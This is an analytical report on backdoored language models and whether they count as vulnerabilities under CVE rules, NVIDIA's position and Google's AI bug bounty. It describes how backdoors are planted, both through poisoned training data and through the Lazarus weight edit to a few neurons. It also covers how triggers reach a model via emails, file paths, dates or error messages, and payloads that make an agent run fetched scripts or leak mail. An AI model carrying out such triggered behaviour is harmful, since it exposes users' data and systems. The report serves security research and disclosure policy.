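A company that downloads a model may already scan the file for malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as subtler, because it is in the model's weights and the file need not contain any malicious code. If a vendor hosts such a model, the model's supplier is partly at fault, but the vendor's customers suffer the consequences.

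### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who can edit a model's weights file doesn't need training data to plant a backdoor. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, released by Microsoft on 10 November 2026) describes a method called Lazarus that plants one by changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up the network.

In a large model, some neurons are dormant, meaning that removing them barely affects the output. Lazarus rewrites the weights of a few of them so that they stay almost inactive on normal input. When the trigger appears, they activate one after another, and each forces the model to produce one token of the payload. Seven tokens are enough for a command that downloads and runs a script, so that payload takes about seven neurons.

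Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an open model for operating a computer. They tuned the edit with 23 examples, and the payload then appeared in 98.8% of triggered cases and in none of the normal cases they tested. Qwen3.6-27B was more resistant, although Zeng and colleagues call it "equally vulnerable". Editing six of its neurons produced the payload in 51% of triggered cases with 23 examples, and in 83.7% with about 2,400. They say the attack also worked on a third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT.

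The method takes little computing power and may not take much expertise. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came up with the central idea on its own in February 2026 while working for one of the researchers. The difficult part is getting write access to the weights, unless the model is open. Anyone can download an open model's weights, edit them and upload the result under a new name, and many users already run compressed or modified versions from public sites instead of the original release. With a private model, the attacker has to be an intruder or an employee who can change the weights before release. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible ways in, and adds that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

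### What is known about vendor-run models

Nearly all of these experiments used open models or models that the researchers trained themselves. The exception is GPT-3.5-turbo, which Souly and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most. This shows that a vendor's service would accept the poisoned data and that the training would work. But the service gives each customer a separate version of the model, so a poisoned dataset would affect only that customer and the people who use its product.

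*Kerkoporta* reports tests of a backdoored model in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and in the open-source agent Pi. The researchers fine-tuned the model themselves and used these products as harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and carries out its commands. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own models did not have the backdoor, so the product names can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

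There is reason to expect vendors' models to be vulnerable too. Vendors also train on web text, and in experiments by Hu and colleagues the attack became more effective as models grew. With the file path as the trigger, success rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as severe in the largest commercial models, but this is a long extrapolation because those models are orders of magnitude larger. Many developers also train on more high-quality text between pre-training and fine-tuning, and nobody knows how well a backdoor would survive that. If a vendor builds on someone else's open model, however, the results for open models apply almost directly.

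### Four ways to deliver a trigger

After an attacker plants a backdoor, the trigger still has to reach the model. Whether the payload harms anyone depends largely on who supplies the trigger.

The simplest way to set off a triggered behaviour is for the attacker to type the trigger. Someone using a jailbreak backdoor would normally do this, adding the trigger to a forbidden question in their own session so that the model answers. Nobody else's data is involved, and if the assistant deletes any mail, it is the attacker's own. The answer might help the attacker hurt someone later, but that harm depends on what the attacker does with it.

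The attacker can also put the trigger in something that another person's assistant will read, such as an email, a web page or a code file. The brass heron message is an example. Hu and colleagues placed their weaker trigger in support tickets, chat messages and logs attached to harmless tasks. Zeng and colleagues found that Lazarus works with triggers in the results an agent gets from its tools, as well as in what the user types. This method gives the attacker the most control of the four, because they can choose both the victim and the moment. A filter for prompt injections may miss the trigger, because the trigger needn't contain an instruction.

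If the trigger is an ordinary phrase, the victim can supply it without being asked to. The file paths containing "anthropic" are meant to occur naturally on a particular company's computers. The backdoor worked equally well on paths that hadn't appeared in the poisoned documents, so the attacker wouldn't need to know exactly how the company names its folders. This lets an attacker target a group of people, but not choose when the backdoor is triggered. The attacker might still find out when it works, because the victim's computer contacts the attacker's server to fetch the script.

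Finally, the trigger can be a date or an event. A model has no clock, so it has to read the date somewhere. Zeng and colleagues give the example of an agent that passes every test and then sees "2027-01-01" on the screen. An error message can also be a trigger. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which an agent was repairing a web server. It worked normally for three turns, but when the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent told the computer to download and run a script from outside. A date trigger could affect everyone who uses the agent on the same day, which would do a lot of damage at once but would probably also reveal the backdoor.

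Suppose that all four triggers set off the same payload in the accountant's email assistant, which forwards a month of mail to a stranger:

| How the trigger arrives | What the attacker does at the time | Whose mail leaks |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker types it in their own session | Types the phrase | The attacker's own, so there is no victim |
| In an email, web page or file | Sends or publishes the phrase | That of the person whose assistant reads it |
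| The victim uses an ordinary phrase | Nothing | That of anyone who happens to use the phrase |
| A date or event | Nothing | That of anyone whose assistant encounters it |

The first row assumes that the assistant can reach only its user's mail, but some products can reach other people's data. A shop's customer service agent, for example, may be able to look up any customer's order, including names and addresses. If an attacker types a trigger into the shop's chat window and the agent responds with other customers' orders, those customers are victims even though the attacker never left their own session.

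## Whether a model itself can have a vulnerability

Suppose a researcher reports that the brass heron sentence makes the accountant's assistant forward her mail, and the vendor confirms that the cause is in the model's weights. The vendor then has to decide whether this is a vulnerability and, if so, whether the vulnerable part is the model, the assistant built around it, or a component that someone tampered with before the vendor received it. The vendor can start with the CVE Program's rules, which govern what can get a CVE ID. The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026.

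### The CVE definition, part by part

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also describes a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that let someone violate an explicit or implied security policy.

A companion catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists known weaknesses, which are general types of flaw. CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* had four entries in April 2026. They cover inputs altered to fool a recognition system, unchecked output from generative AI, untrusted text that ends up in a prompt, and insecure model settings. None describes a behaviour that someone planted through training. This needn't prevent a CVE record, which must state the type or cause of the flaw but doesn't have to take it from CWE's list.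 According to a note on the same CWE page, CWE characterises most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data, so the fact that weights are only numbers doesn't rule out a flaw in them.

"Product" is a loose term. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) says that practitioners expect a product to be some kind of artificial information processing system, and that nobody can narrow this much further. The email assistant is clearly a product, because a company offers it and the accountant uses it. A model can also be a product if somebody distributes it separately, as Meta does with Llama 4. The model inside the assistant is more like a component, so the vendor can call the assistant vulnerable without settling whether a model can be vulnerable.

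The weakness must also be exploitable, and here a stranger can exploit it with one email. The harm depends on what the sentence makes the assistant do. Forwarding the mail breaches confidentiality, but the rules recommend against calling the weakness a vulnerability if the assistant only insults its user, because that has no security impact. The rules' examples of security impact are an attacker gaining access, a target becoming less available, and any other violation of security policy.

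The last example leaves it arguable whether a backdoor that works as a jailbreak is a vulnerability. A vendor's ban on instructions for making weapons is certainly a policy, and the trigger violates it, but the definition doesn't make clear whether the ban is a *security* policy.

### Weakness, vulnerability and supply-chain compromise

Spring and colleagues, several of whom worked at CERT/CC, distinguish three levels that people often confuse. The broadest is the category of flaw, which CWE records. Below it is the vulnerability in a particular product, which gets a CVE ID. The narrowest is each computer or service that runs the vulnerable product. A supply-chain compromise is an event in which someone tampers with a component before it reaches the product's maker, so it is not a fourth level.

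| Term | What it refers to | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | A type of flaw found in many products | Training on unvetted data can teach a model hidden behaviours |
| Vulnerability | An exploitable flaw in one product | This assistant forwards mail when it reads the brass heron sentence |
| Affected system | A computer or service running that product | The vendor's servers |
| Supply-chain compromise | An act of tampering upstream | Someone published the backdoored checkpoint that the vendor built on |

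A compromise can therefore cause a vulnerability, and the same case can be both. Each can also occur alone. The jailbreak phrase that a model learned by accident from hobbyists' web pages involves no compromise, but it could still be a vulnerability if it exposed someone's data. If an intruder planted a phrase that only switches the assistant from English to French, that would be a compromise, and the vendor should worry about what else the intruder did. But the switch itself would not be a vulnerability, because it harms nobody's security.

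### Malicious code and tampered products

Numbering authorities, which are organisations authorised by the CVE programme, assign CVE IDs. Many are vendors that assign IDs for their own products. Under the programme's rules, a numbering authority must not treat "general purpose deliberately malicious code" as a vulnerability. It may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to become malicious, such as through a backdoor or supply-chain compromise. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* (2024) lists both provisions among the criteria that version 4.0 of the rules clarified.

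The attack by Hu and colleagues, in which a backdoored agent downloads and runs a script, illustrates the difference. The agent can get a CVE ID because it is a legitimate product that someone has corrupted, while the script can't because it is malicious code. XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, is a precedent from conventional software. A backdoor found in two of its releases in 2024 received the identifier CVE-2024-3094.

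The email assistant fits the rule on tampered products, though not perfectly. An intruder who edited the weights after training would have modified a clean product, but if the poison was in the pre-training text, no clean version ever existed. However, the rule also covers "similar supply chain compromises", and it would be odd to exclude an attack because it began before the model was trained.

A harder case is an open model that someone has edited with the Lazarus method and uploaded under a new name. The original model is unaffected. One could call the copy a tampered product, or simply malware that the uploader made to do harm. The rules support either reading.

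The rules also define "may" as discretionary, unlike "must" (mandatory) and "should" (recommended), so two numbering authorities could reach opposite decisions about the same backdoor and both comply. Another rule says that an authority that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an ID, so that people can at least discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue. This makes refusal somewhat harder.

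The brass heron sentence may get past a filter for prompt injections, but the rules recommend against treating the bypass of an inherently imperfect detection method as a vulnerability in its own right. The record should therefore describe the forwarding of mail and mention the filter's failure only as a detail, if at all.

### Products that exist only on the vendor's servers

A product that customers can't install is still eligible for a CVE ID. Under the CVE rules, numbering authorities must not refuse an ID solely because of the type of technology, such as cloud services, artificial intelligence or machine learning. If every affected product exists only as a hosted service, the record must be tagged to show this. The record must also identify an affected product, which is awkward when the vendor replaces models without giving them public version numbers, but the rules allow dates as well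 as versions. A record for the email assistant could list the assistant as affected from March to June.

There is good reason to publish one, because the rules recommend disclosure and an ID when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when people other than the vendor need to act or assess their risk. The accountant needs to act because she has clients to warn.

In practice, the vendor usually makes the first decision on whether a flaw gets a CVE ID. OpenAI is a numbering authority for its own products, and its policy is that it "will generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues" (OpenAI, 2025), whereas Microsoft has promised IDs for critical flaws in its cloud services. OpenAI also excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", which include jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour or content. If the email assistant were OpenAI's, the leak would fall within the policy's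 general scope because it compromises the confidentiality of data, but it might also be excluded because a model's behaviour causes it. OpenAI would probably not assign an ID in any case, because the leak would be a server-side issue.

The word "generally" in OpenAI's policy allows exceptions, so the policy may not break the rule against refusing on grounds of technology alone, but it fits poorly with that rule. A researcher who disagrees with a vendor's refusal has two routes. If the flaw is already public and the vendor has refused, hasn't answered within 72 hours, or has announced in advance that it won't assign IDs, an organisation higher up in the programme must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If the flaw is still private and the vendor says that no vulnerability exists, she must use the programme's dispute procedure. The first route looks quicker, but publishing a working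 trigger before the vendor has dealt with it would let anyone who reads it steal mail.

### NVIDIA's case against CVE IDs for models

The most developed argument against giving models CVE IDs is in NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. NVIDIA makes most of the chips that AI developers use, and it also publishes models and the software that runs them, so it would have to handle such IDs itself. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

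1. CVE IDs exist to track discrete weaknesses that someone can fix.
2. Most attacks on models exploit normal inference, in which the model maps inputs to outputs as it was trained to, or a badly designed application around the model.
3. Any model with unrestricted access is open to these attacks, so an ID for one model only restates that a known family of attacks exists.
4. IDs therefore belong to applications and to frameworks, the software that loads and runs models.

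NVIDIA's main analogy is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, a website's search box. The database works as designed when it runs the commands. The fault lies with the website, which should have cleaned up the text before passing it on. On this view, an application that lets strangers query a model without limits is at fault in the same way.

The CVE rules are less strict about whether a vulnerability must be discrete and fixable than the first premise suggests. They recommend assigning an ID whether or not a fix is available, and they use the "independently fixable" test mainly to work out whether two reports describe one vulnerability or two. Flaws that nobody can patch have also received IDs before. For example, CVE-2004-2761 covers the MD5 algorithm, which turns a file into a short fingerprint. Attackers learned to make two files with the same fingerprint,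 and the only real remedy was to stop using MD5.

Spring and colleagues count retiring a vulnerable system as a fix. By that standard, the email vendor can fix the assistant by switching to a different model, even if nobody can remove the backdoor from the old one.

**Normal inference.** The second premise works well for jailbreaks and most attempts to extract training data, but it is harder to apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model also applies its weights exactly as trained. When the assistant reads the brass heron sentence and forwards the mail, the calculation is correct. If "normal" means "as trained", the premise is true by definition and no model can ever be faulty. If it means "as the developer intended", the backdoor isn't normal. NVIDIA seems to mean the second, since it suggests asking whether the model has failed its "intended inference function" in a way that violates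 a security property.

The SQL analogy fails at the same point. If someone had altered the database so that one odd search term returned every customer's password, few people would blame the website. The website's developers couldn't clean up the input either, since they wouldn't know which term to remove. The email vendor is in the same position with the brass heron sentence. The vendor could block the leak by requiring the accountant's approval before any mail leaves her account. Spring and colleagues would call this a mitigation, because it reduces the harm but leaves the cause in place.

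The third premise, that the problem affects all models, is NVIDIA's best point. If every language model is open to prompt injection, assigning an ID to that flaw in one of them doesn't help a customer choose a safer one. Spring and colleagues distinguish flaws in a learning algorithm, which many models inherit, from flaws in a "model object", meaning one particular trained model. The premise is about the first kind, but a planted backdoor is the second, since an unrelated model would treat the brass heron sentence as ordinary text.

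Even for shared flaws, practice in conventional software is less consistent than NVIDIA's argument implies. Semgrep compares two attacks on HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate. Rapid Reset affected many products but led to a single CVE ID for the protocol, while CONTINUATION Flood led to dozens of IDs for individual products and none for the protocol. Flaws common to a whole class of products have therefore received IDs, but because they are shared, it has been hard to predict whether the protocol or the individual products would get them.

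A vendor that runs an assistant could accept NVIDIA's whole argument and still give the brass heron flaw a CVE ID. The record has to name a product, and the natural one is the assistant, which is an application. EchoLeak's CVE ID, for example, is assigned to Microsoft 365 Copilot, not to the model inside it.

The question matters more when several companies use the same model. Suppose five firms build email assistants on one backdoored checkpoint. The rules require a single ID if the products are vulnerable because they share "vulnerable code", and recommend separate IDs if that isn't the reason or the authority isn't sure. Nobody has settled whether weights count as code. If they do, one record covers the checkpoint and all five assistants, and a sixth firm considering the checkpoint can look it up. Otherwise, there could be five records, none of which has to name the checkpoint, and the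 sixth firm may not find out that it is backdoored.

### NVIDIA's exception for planted backdoors

NVIDIA itself accepts that a CVE ID may have value in "one edge case", poisoned training data, because the attacker has compromised a specific set of weights that people can identify and track. The exception covers deliberate poisoning that plants a reproducible backdoor in those weights. The brass heron behaviour would qualify if it came from poisoned data. It also passes the two tests that NVIDIA proposes for any model flaw, because the model fails at its intended job in a way that breaches confidentiality and the problem is unique to that model.

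However, the exception mentions only poisoned training data, while NVIDIA lists "tampered weights" among the supply-chain issues that should not get CVE IDs. Read literally, NVIDIA's scheme could allow an ID for a poisoned model but not for a model with the same trigger and payload that someone edited directly, as in the Lazarus attack. This is probably an oversight, since the reason for the exception, that there is a specific and trackable set of weights, applies equally to both.

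The requirement that the poisoning be deliberate is harder to defend. Intent is part of what makes a behaviour a backdoor, but the CVE definition of a vulnerability doesn't mention it. NVIDIA may want the requirement to exclude ordinary model errors, though its other conditions, that the behaviour is reproducible and specific to one model, already exclude most of them.

Tests of vendor-run models are hard for outsiders to reproduce. An outsider can't identify the weight file she tested, and the vendor may have replaced it by the time anyone tries to repeat her test. Only the vendor can show that NVIDIA's conditions are met, because it can check its own archive.

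### Supply-chain checks or a vulnerability record

NVIDIA thinks supply-chain measures are often better than CVE IDs, even for planted backdoors. It recommends tracking where data came from (provenance) and checking that files are authentic. Checking authenticity usually involves a digital signature, which shows that a file has not changed since its publisher released it.

These measures would stop some of the attacks described so far. An email vendor that checked signatures would notice if an intruder had edited its stored weights, provided the intruder couldn't sign the new file. It would also avoid an altered copy of a well-known model passed off as the original. But if the publisher of a checkpoint planted the backdoor, or trained on poisoned pages without noticing, the signature would still be valid. Provenance records might show that the pages came from the public web, as most pre-training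 text does.

Prevention also doesn't help people find out about an attack that has already succeeded. Boisvert and colleagues found that a backdoor in a checkpoint survived fine-tuning on clean data, so companies that have built on a bad checkpoint need to be told, and whoever discovers the backdoor may not know them. CVE records exist to spread such information. Zafran's *No CVE No Problem* adds that writing detection rules and setting repair deadlines become harder if every researcher describes the same poisoning attack differently. Zafran is a security vendor with an interest in having more such records, but the point seems right.

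An ID can also create an obligation to patch. According to Spring and colleagues, US rules that tell civilian agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities are usually understood to mean those in the National Vulnerability Database, and the database accepts only flaws with CVE IDs. Commercial scanners similarly look up the version of each program they find. An agency that runs a backdoored open model on its own machines might therefore have no duty to remove it, and get no automatic warning, until someone assigns an ID.

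This argument is weaker for vendor-run models, because customers can't scan or replace them. It then rests only on warning victims and putting pressure on the vendor. Vendors may need that pressure. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a report on an expert workshop, records several participants' concern that AI flaws attract so much attention that organisations may prefer not to look for them in their own systems.

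In *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024) propose a separate database for AI vulnerabilities, with its own "AI-CVE" identifiers and list of weaknesses. They argue that existing databases suit static flaws in code but not flaws that come from data or training. Each record would have 15 fields, including details of the model, the root cause, how to exploit the flaw and how to reduce the harm.

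Several of these fields would be useful for recording a backdoor, but the worked example supports NVIDIA's complaint. It describes membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The example names both Google's and Amazon's prediction services and rates the severity at 9.0 out of 10. Because the attack works on many models that reveal detailed probabilities, the record reads more like an entry for a type of attack than for a flaw in a product.

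The AI Vulnerability Database, run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, is already a register of this kind. Anyone can submit a vulnerability, and each one gets its own ID. But *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public vulnerability entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and notes that the database covers flaws in development, not deployment. Few security teams would therefore learn about a backdoored email assistant from the database.

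The case for extending ordinary vulnerability records to planted backdoors is stronger than the case for relying on supply-chain checks. Companies need those checks anyway, but checking incoming files can't replace a public notice that a particular model is unsafe.

### The CVE AI Working Group's unpublished playbook

The CVE Program has had a working group on these questions since August 2024, according to Zafran. The group surveyed its members about which AI cases deserve an ID, and the *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) from 22 January describe the results as "surprisingly mixed". Members were then still trying to agree on how a model, a system, an architecture and a parameter differ. The group published a blog post on AI-related CVE IDs on 18 February and then began a more practical guide.

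The group presented a draft of this guide, which it called a playbook, to the programme's board on 1 October 2025. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the draft was for organisations that release products containing AI and was meant to clarify when a flaw should get an ID. It focused on prompt injection and on bugs in how software loads model files, which can let a malicious file run code. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position. The minutes don't mention backdoors or poisoning.

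The board hadn't decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and there is no sign that either has appeared. The CVE Program (2026) held a large online forum on AI in July, but it was about the surge in flaws that AI tools are finding in ordinary software, and the playbook doesn't appear in the notes. The list of changes in version 4.2.0 of the rules includes nothing specific to AI. A numbering authority that receives a report of a backdoored model today has to work from the general rules.

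### AI flaws in the CVE list so far

There were once almost no records of flaws in models themselves. According to the 2023 workshop report, only one was known in the National Vulnerability Database as of September 2022. That record, CVE-2019-20634, concerned Proofpoint's email protection software. An attacker could copy the software's spam-filtering model by studying its responses, then use the copy to write messages that the filter would let through. NVIDIA argues that copying a model in this way reflects poor access control by the application. The record is compatible with that view, since the affected product is Proofpoint's software rather than a model on its own.

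Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, made a much larger count, covering about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. These were too many to read by hand, so Maugeri built an "actor-critic" system of several AI agents, in which one part proposes a classification and another criticises it. The system classified each record as unrelated to AI, AI supply chain, or adversarial AI. It then matched the adversarial records to attack types in the NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues.

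| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related | 1.57% | 2,010 |

Maugeri and NVIDIA use "supply chain" differently. Maugeri uses it for traditional vulnerabilities in the software that AI products depend on, such as a bug in a library. NVIDIA treats a backdoored model as a supply-chain problem, whereas Maugeri puts poisoning attacks in the adversarial group. If the figures are taken at face value, about two thirds of AI-related records concern ordinary software flaws, which fits NVIDIA's view of where most vulnerabilities are.

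The adversarial figure is less certain than it looks from the percentages, because such records are rare. If the system wrongly labelled 0.1% of the other records as adversarial, about 130 of the 670 would be mistakes. CVE descriptions are also short, and Maugeri recommends that future studies use the full advisories as well. The study found more adversarial records from 2024 onwards, but some types of attack in the NIST catalogue are still poorly represented.

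Counts also vary with what people regard as AI-related. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, found 2,130 AI-related CVE records in 2025, 34.6% more than the year before. Maugeri's system found fewer in almost five years.

None of this work identifies a CVE ID for a backdoor in a model's weights, and no such ID is publicly known. One could still exist, because the CVE list is very long and a brief description might not mention weights or training. But if vendors had started treating planted behaviours in models as vulnerabilities, at least one case would probably have attracted attention.

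The absence of an ID doesn't prove that the rules exclude backdoors. Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors in the published research themselves, and the rules forbid IDs for vulnerabilities created deliberately for research or education. The rules also recommend against IDs for products that were never publicly available, which covers most models that exist only in a laboratory. Nobody has publicly reported a malicious backdoor in a widely used vendor-run model, so numbering authorities have had little occasion to decide whether one qualifies.

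## Google's condition that a victim's account or data must change

The CVE rules leave each numbering authority to decide whether a backdoored model is vulnerable, but Google has been more specific about its own models. In October 2023 it published a table of the AI bugs it would pay outside researchers to report. Two rows under the heading "Manipulating Models" cover backdoors and tampered training data. Google (2023) accepts reports of either only when the model's output is "used to change the state of a victim's account or data". The brass heron sentence therefore qualifies if it makes the assistant delete the accountant's mail, but not if it only makes the assistant lie to her about what the mail says.

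### What the two rows require

The first row covers backdoors, and the second covers attacks in which someone manipulates the training data "to influence the model's output in a victim's session". A backdoor created by poisoned web pages fits both rows. A backdoor that an intruder adds by editing the weights fits only the first, because the training data wasn't touched. Poisoned pages that slant every answer on some topic fit the second row better, because that row doesn't require a specific input or a reliable effect.

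Besides the state change, the backdoor row requires, among other things, that the attacker can trigger the behaviour reliably. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024), who both work at Google, explain that when staff can't reproduce a reported effect, they don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the effect appears about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, they would need about 300 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A trigger that works 92% of the time, like the brass heron sentence, would almost certainly work within two attempts.

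The attacker must also use a specific input. A sentence in an email clearly counts, but some backdoors are triggered without any outside cue. In *Silent Sabotage*, Yang (2026) manipulated the instructions of language models that control simulated robots, so that a rare sequence of the robot's own past actions made it stop or crash. Read strictly, the requirement excludes this behaviour, though an attacker who can give the robot ordinary jobs might still be able to lead it through the sequence.

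The row covers only models that Google both owns and operates. If a firm builds a product on one of Google's open Gemma models and runs it on the firm's own servers, Google doesn't operate that copy. If Google hosts another developer's model for cloud customers, it operates the model but doesn't own it. A backdoor in either model falls outside the row, even if it deletes users' email. This is a reasonable limit for a bounty, because Google can't repair a copy that someone else runs, but it doesn't affect whether the firm's customers are in danger.

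The victim has to be someone other than the attacker. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* require researchers to target only their own accounts, so a researcher would demonstrate the attack by sending the trigger to a second account of her own, which stands in for the victim's.

Finally, the victim's account or data must change. Examples include a deleted message, a new forwarding rule, or a message sent in the accountant's name. Google doesn't specify who or what has to make the change. Read literally, "used to change" covers an assistant that edits a file, other software that acts on the model's output, and a user who pastes the output into a document herself. The 2023 condition also doesn't say how large the change must be. If a chatbot saves its conversations, even an insult could count, because it becomes part of the victim's stored data, though Google presumably didn't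 intend to pay for that.

### Abuse risks and security vulnerabilities

According to Google's *What is an abuse risk?*, Google first classifies each report it receives as a security vulnerability, a significant abuse risk or a non-issue. An abuse risk is a product feature that can do unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. For example, a social app may let people check which of their contacts have joined. If the app doesn't limit these checks, a spammer can use them to build a large database of users.

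According to the abuse rules, a security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, whereas an abuse risk often comes with the feature itself. Google would usually keep the contact search and add a limit, because the search is useful and only large-scale misuse is a problem.

Until October 2025, the AI table was part of the abuse rules, so paying for a report of a backdoor didn't commit Google to calling the backdoor a security vulnerability. The term "vulnerability" was ambiguous even within those rules, which listed the AI cases as "qualifying vulnerabilities" and included both traditional security flaws and risks specific to AI among them.

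By Google's definitions, a backdoor looks more like a security vulnerability than an abuse risk. The accountant wants an assistant that can delete mail, but nobody wants a sentence about a heron to trigger the deletion, so Google could remove that behaviour without taking away anything useful. Deleting mail without asking for confirmation is closer to an abuse risk, and a confirmation step is the kind of safeguard Google has in mind. One report could describe both the backdoor and the missing confirmation step.

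The abuse rules set rewards by impact and probability. A high-impact attack earned up to $13,337 if Google considered it highly probable, but only $1,337 if it considered it improbable. The probability rating accounts for anything the attacker needs beforehand. Backdoors are awkward to rate because planting one may be very hard, while using it takes a single email. If the panel counted the planting as a prerequisite, the brass heron report could lose nine tenths of its maximum reward. Counting it would be strange if the researcher had found the trigger in the live model, because the backdoor would already have been planted.

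### The case for the condition

Google's table gives no reason for the condition. However, Brown and Jaycox explain why the company left jailbreaks out of the programme, and much of their reasoning carries over to backdoors that only produce text. The argument for the condition would go roughly like this:

1. A bug bounty should pay for harm that staff can verify and that falls on someone other than the person causing it.
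2. Staff can verify a change to a victim's account or data.
3. Staff often can't verify the harm done by bad text, and content channels are a better place to deal with it.
4. The bounty should therefore cover a backdoor only if it changes a victim's account or data.

The first premise is sensible for a programme that pays strangers. Brown and Jaycox point out that a jailbreak typically affects the user's own session, which makes it hard to say how much harm it does. The volume of reports is another reason to require demonstrable harm. In its first year, the AI programme received a manageable number of reports, just over 140, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, close to the rate for Google's other bounties. By March 2026, Google was warning of a massive surge in AI-generated reports to its open-source programme, some about bugs that didn't exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google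 praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

But this premise is about what a company should pay for. A flaw can be a vulnerability even if nobody is paid for reporting it, as happens with products that have no bounty. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think the security team should handle a backdoor that the programme doesn't cover.

The second premise is mostly right. A tester can compare a mailbox before and after the trigger arrives, and nobody has to judge whether a missing message is offensive or misleading. But the comparison doesn't prove that the trigger caused the mail to disappear. In the earlier example, the assistant also deleted mail after 2 of 1,000 ordinary messages, so a single deletion after the trigger could be the same fault. Three deletions in three attempts would be very hard to explain that way, because the chance of three such faults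 in a row, if they are independent, is 0.002³, or eight in a billion.

The third premise has the most support from Google and fits backdoors least well. Brown and Jaycox write that duplicate jailbreaks are hard to identify, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a bug. They add that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so removing all of them may be impossible. Neither problem is as serious for backdoors, because an attacker plants a limited number of them and two reports that contain the same odd phrase are obviously about the same backdoor. Some cases would be doubtful, since close variants of a trigger may also work.

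In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) give another reason for using content channels. They say Google's AI safety teams need the model version and context recorded in product feedback to diagnose the behaviour and train the whole model to avoid it. The model version would be very useful in a backdoor investigation because outsiders usually can't see it. But more training may not remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues found that one survived fine-tuning on clean data. Training also doesn't reveal who planted the behaviour or what else they planted, and a team that expects poor answers may not think to look for an attacker.

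Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. It also requires that staff can verify harm only when an account or its data has changed, which is false because they can verify a leak that changes neither.

### Leaked data and false information

The agents that Zhang and Pei trained looked up a user's stored details and sent them to the attacker's server in a request disguised as a web search. This did not change the user's account, so the leak does not meet Google's condition, though it is still easy to verify. A researcher can put a random 20-character string, which nobody could plausibly guess, in her second account, send the trigger from her first, and check whether the string reaches a server she controls.

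The condition can also cover one leak and exclude another that does the same damage. If the assistant emails a tax return to an attacker, that is a state change because it sends a message from the accountant's account. But it may change nothing if it sends the attacker the same document hidden in a web request.

A state-change test can therefore miss a breach of confidentiality, which seems a decisive objection to Google's condition. Google also doesn't apply the test consistently in its table. It accepts attacks that extract sensitive, non-public information from training data, without requiring that anyone's account change. A researcher might get a leak accepted under the table's general row for other flaws that meet the programme's ordinary standards. But that row is for flaws "other than what is listed above", and backdoors are listed above it, so it may not cover a leak caused by a backdoor.

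False information is a harder case. Suppose the accountant asks for a summary of a supplier's email, and the triggered assistant replaces the supplier's bank details with the attacker's. She pays the invoice, and the money goes to the attacker. Her bank balance has changed, but "account" presumably means her Google account, and her mailbox still contains the original email with the correct details.

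A defender of the condition could reply that chatbots make mistakes constantly, that products warn users to check important answers, and that Google can't treat each mistake as an attack. Even a critic who wants much wider bounties accepts part of this argument. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes rewards for almost any flaw that could do substantial harm, but excludes simple user error, such as relying on a model's invented facts in a critical situation despite the warning.

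The planted bank details are a different kind of mistake, because they appear when the attacker wants them to and always benefit the attacker. They are also easy to test for, because a tester can count how often one particular account number appears with and without the trigger, rather than judge whether a summary is fair. The third premise is plausible for vague or unpleasant answers, but it doesn't justify excluding a specific falsehood that an attacker can produce on demand.

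Google applies a looser condition to prompt injections. Its table covers injections into any tool whose response people or software use to make decisions that directly affect victims. Suppose a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV and a hiring tool ranks that applicant first. The other applicants are victims of the decision, so the report can qualify even if nobody's account changes. If the CV instead contains a trigger that someone planted in the model during training, the applicants suffer the same harm, but the table's backdoor row also requires a change to a victim's account or data. There is no obvious reason to treat the planted behaviour more strictly, particularly as it suggests that someone has tampered with the model.

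### Small harms to very many people

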